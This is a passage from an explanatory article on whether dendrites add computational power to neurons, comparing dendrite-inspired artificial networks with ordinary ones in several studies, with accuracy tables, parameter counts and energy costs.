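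It is risky to assume that the rest of the detail is always disposable, though, because it may serve a function we don't know about. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce rhythms that control muscles, and a program could easily reproduce them. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Open Philanthropy that the cells' biophysics also lets the circuit switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most computer models of it fail to do.

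A neuron takes in perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and puts out about 10. Several experts Carlsmith consulted thought its job must therefore be fairly simple, but that needs a further argument, because a problem with a small input and output can still require a lot of computation. Factoring a number of about 800 bits took some 900 years of processor time, though the number and its factors fit in a few lines of text.

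As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching an L5 neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. So far, researchers have trained only simulated cells on such tasks.

Networks of simulated neurons show how large the gap between simulating and doing can be. He, Du and Huang (2026), in *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation*, built image classifiers from compartmental models with the shape of a mouse L2/3 cell, and compared them with ordinary networks of the same architecture:

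| Task | Simulated neurons | Ordinary units |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), fully connected | 98.42% | 98.45% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 98.96% | 99.06% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), fully connected | 52.63% | 52.95% |

The fully connected network for photographs took a week to train on one graphics processor. He et al. estimate that a single pass through ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs, would take a month. Training usually needs dozens of passes.

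The dendrites were passive, so this did not test nonlinear branches. Each image stayed on for half a second so that the voltages could settle. He and colleagues show that the average voltages then obey the same equation as an ordinary layer, with the dendrites contributing only fixed multipliers to the weights, which implies equal accuracy. In the convolutional network, the convolutional layers had no dendrites.

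The simulated neurons did have one advantage, on images that He and colleagues had altered slightly to mislead a different network. Under strong attacks of one kind, the fully connected networks of simulated neurons scored about 5 percentage points higher than ordinary ones on digits and about 4 points higher on photographs. On digits, networks of single-compartment neurons lost this advantage as the attacks got stronger, so the dendrites seem to have contributed to it.

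Simulated neurons also have more adjustable parameters than artificial units. Deistler and colleagues trained a network with 64 detailed hidden neurons on handwritten digits. It had 51,000 synaptic weights, as many as an ordinary network with the same wiring, and another 55,000 parameters for the channels in the cells' membranes.

### Putting branches into an artificial network

An approach that takes less computation is to keep the artificial unit and copy only the shape of the dendritic tree. *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2024) does this with a layer of "dendrites" feeding a layer of "somata". Each dendrite receives 16 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, applies a nonlinear function to their weighted sum and connects to one soma. An ordinary hidden unit receives all 784 pixels, so it has 49 times as many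 input weights.

They tried several ways of choosing the pixels. The most efficient was to take them from a small patch of the image, as cells in the visual cortex do. They also tested a version in which every dendrite receives the whole image. These are the best accuracies each design reached, in networks of various sizes:

| Images | Dendrites, small patches | Dendrites, whole image | Ordinary network |
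|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Clothing | 90.3% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| Japanese characters | 91.9% | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 83.2% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 57.0% | 60.1% | 49.1% |

Except on the photographs, the differences in accuracy are small. Accordingly, Chavlis and Poirazi wrote in the abstract of the version published in 2025 that dendritic networks match or outperform ordinary ones, whereas they had written only "outperform" in the preprint. The saving in parameters is much larger. Networks whose dendrites received only part of the image could match the best ordinary network with 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters.

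The dendritic networks were also less prone to overfitting, which means learning the training images too closely to do well on new ones. As the ordinary networks grew, their loss (the measure of error used in training) rose on new clothing images, but the dendritic networks' loss did not. Standard remedies such as stopping the training early helped the ordinary networks, but not as much as the dendritic design did.

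In a harder test, the networks were trained on the clothing images one class at a time, which tends to make a network forget the earlier classes. The version with small patches scored 59.7% and the ordinary network 28.5%. Chavlis and Poirazi also report that dendritic networks perform better on noisy images, but their score combines accuracy with penalties for the number of parameters and the length of training, so a smaller network gets a better score even if it is no more accurate.

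Much of this benefit comes from having few connections and sampling small patches of the image, rather than from dendrites specifically. Chavlis and Poirazi compared their design with networks that had equally few connections, placed at random. When both kinds of network sampled the image in the same way, the gap narrowed, though the tree-shaped ones stayed ahead. Sampling small patches suits images because neighbouring pixels tend to be related. Convolutional networks, which have used this fact for decades, do far better. An ordinary one in a study described below classifies 93% of the same CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

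### The same number of weights

When a dendritic network performs better with fewer weights, the advantage might come from its branches or from its sparsity. To separate these explanations, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, gave dendritic and non-dendritic networks the same number of weights and the same amount of arithmetic. Poirazi also co-wrote this study.

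Their dendritic unit has K branches. Each branch can receive every output of the previous layer and applies its own nonlinear function, and the unit passes on the sum of the branches. If a layer of D ordinary units receives input from another D units, it has D² weights. With N dendritic units in each layer, the number is K × N². The two are equal when

N = D / √K

A layer of units with 4 branches each can have half as many units as an ordinary layer, and a layer of units with 16 branches each can have a quarter as many.

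Wu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network. The dendritic version performed about as well as the standard one as long as it had at least a quarter as many units. This was still true after they removed 85% of the weights from both. They report similar results with another image collection, with speech recognition, and with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

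A unit with 16 branches can stand in for four ordinary units, but it also has four times as many weights as one of them. The branches therefore reduce the number of units needed, but not the number of weights or operations. Wu and colleagues conclude that the higher capacity reported in earlier studies came mainly from sparse wiring and less redundancy, not from the nonlinear branches themselves.

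Having fewer units is still useful because fewer outputs have to be moved, and moving data can take much more energy than computing with it. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. A layer with a quarter of the units sends a quarter as many outputs to the next layer. A brain with fewer neurons would similarly have fewer long axons to build and power.

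Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CADC*, found a similar pattern on a different kind of hardware. Some experimental chips store weights in grids and do the arithmetic inside them. A large layer doesn't fit in one grid, so the chip splits each weighted sum into pieces and has to store, move and add the partial sums. Dong and colleagues treated each grid as a dendrite and set negative partial sums to zero before adding them.

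With the smallest grids, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.4% to 93.1%, while VGG-16's accuracy on a harder dataset rose from 72.3% to 73.3%. More than half of the partial sums in both networks became zero, so the chip could skip them. In hardware simulations, this reduced the overhead of storing and moving partial sums by 29% and the overhead of adding them by 48%.

The shape of the nonlinear function mattered much more than its presence. Real dendrites can saturate or amplify, so Dong and colleagues also tried applying a square root or a square to the positive sums. With the square root, accuracy fell to 60.8% for ResNet-18 and 35.2% for VGG-16. The square reduced accuracy less but was still worse than having no dendrites. The square root performed best only in a network of spiking units.

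On some tasks, extra weights may not substitute for dendrites. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Iyer and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train networks on several tasks at once. A network with dendrites and sparse activity did far better than an ordinary one with 500,000 more parameters. They argue that a network with dendrites is therefore not equivalent to a larger ordinary network.

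That is true only of what the networks learned, not of what they can represent. The ordinary network failed because adjusting its weights for one task undid what it had learned for another. A large enough network of simple units could still reproduce what the trained dendritic network does. The experiment also changed dendrites and sparse activity at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

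### XOR in a single switch

*Ovonic switches enable energy-efficient dendrite-like computing* describes an electronic XOR gate with one active component, a switch. The switch is made from a glassy compound of germanium and selenium with some antimony and tellurium added, and it conducts only when the voltage across it exceeds a threshold in either direction. The two inputs oppose each other, so the switch turns on when they differ and stays off when they are equal.

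The switch has the same truth table as a dCaAP, but it responds to the difference between its inputs rather than their sum, so it doesn't need to suppress its response when the total input is too large.

The researchers then added a third input to represent inhibition, which in the 2020 dendrite model restores the spike when both excitatory pathways are active. Their circuit feeds the output of one XOR gate into another and also needs two amplifiers. It correctly outputs 1 when all three inputs are on. But two XOR gates in a row compute parity, so the circuit also outputs 1 when inhibition is the only input. In the dendrite model, inhibition alone pulls the voltage away from threshold and can't produce a spike.

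The researchers converted a 512 × 512 pixel photograph to black and white and fed each pixel into the XOR gate together with its neighbour. The gate spiked wherever the two differed, which marks the edges of objects, and its output matched a computer program's on every pixel. This shows that a small device can do a job that normally takes several transistors, whether or not dendrites do it the same way.

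### Structure or more simple units

The argument for adding dendrites to artificial networks is that a layer of identical, fully connected units loses useful information about which inputs belong together. Results from the small image classifiers support this, since networks with that information built in needed far fewer weights. Makarov and colleagues add that a threshold in each branch can filter out some kinds of error before they reach the soma, which a unit that only averages its inputs can't do.

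The argument against copying dendrites is that networks of simple units can compute anything a dendritic neuron can, and engineers already know how to build, train and run such units in very large numbers. Engineers have also adopted some dendrite-like arrangements without copying neurons. Wu and colleagues point out that many networks pool the outputs of neighbouring units into one signal, much as a soma combines signals from its branches. Carlsmith notes that artificial networks work well with several different activation functions, which suggests that the exact form of the nonlinearity often matters little.

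Current hardware favours simple units. Graphics processors multiply large, full tables of numbers efficiently but gain little when most entries are zero. The dendritic networks of Chavlis and Poirazi have few connections, but standard software still calculates the missing ones, then sets them back to zero in an extra step. Training these networks therefore took more arithmetic than training ordinary networks of the same dimensions, despite their having far fewer weights. Chavlis and Poirazi write that avoiding this would require custom software.

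Dendritic layers compare more favorably if moving data is the main constraint, because they can store fewer bits of intermediate results during training. Wu and colleagues compare an ordinary layer of 8 units with an equivalent dendritic layer of 4 units with 4 branches each. At 16 bits per number, the ordinary layer stores 8 numbers, or 128 bits. The dendritic layer would store 20 numbers, one for each branch and unit, or 320 bits. But if each branch just turns negative sums into zero, training only requires a record of whether the branch was on or off, which takes one bit. The dendritic layer then needs 16 bits for its branches and 64 for its units, or 80 in all.
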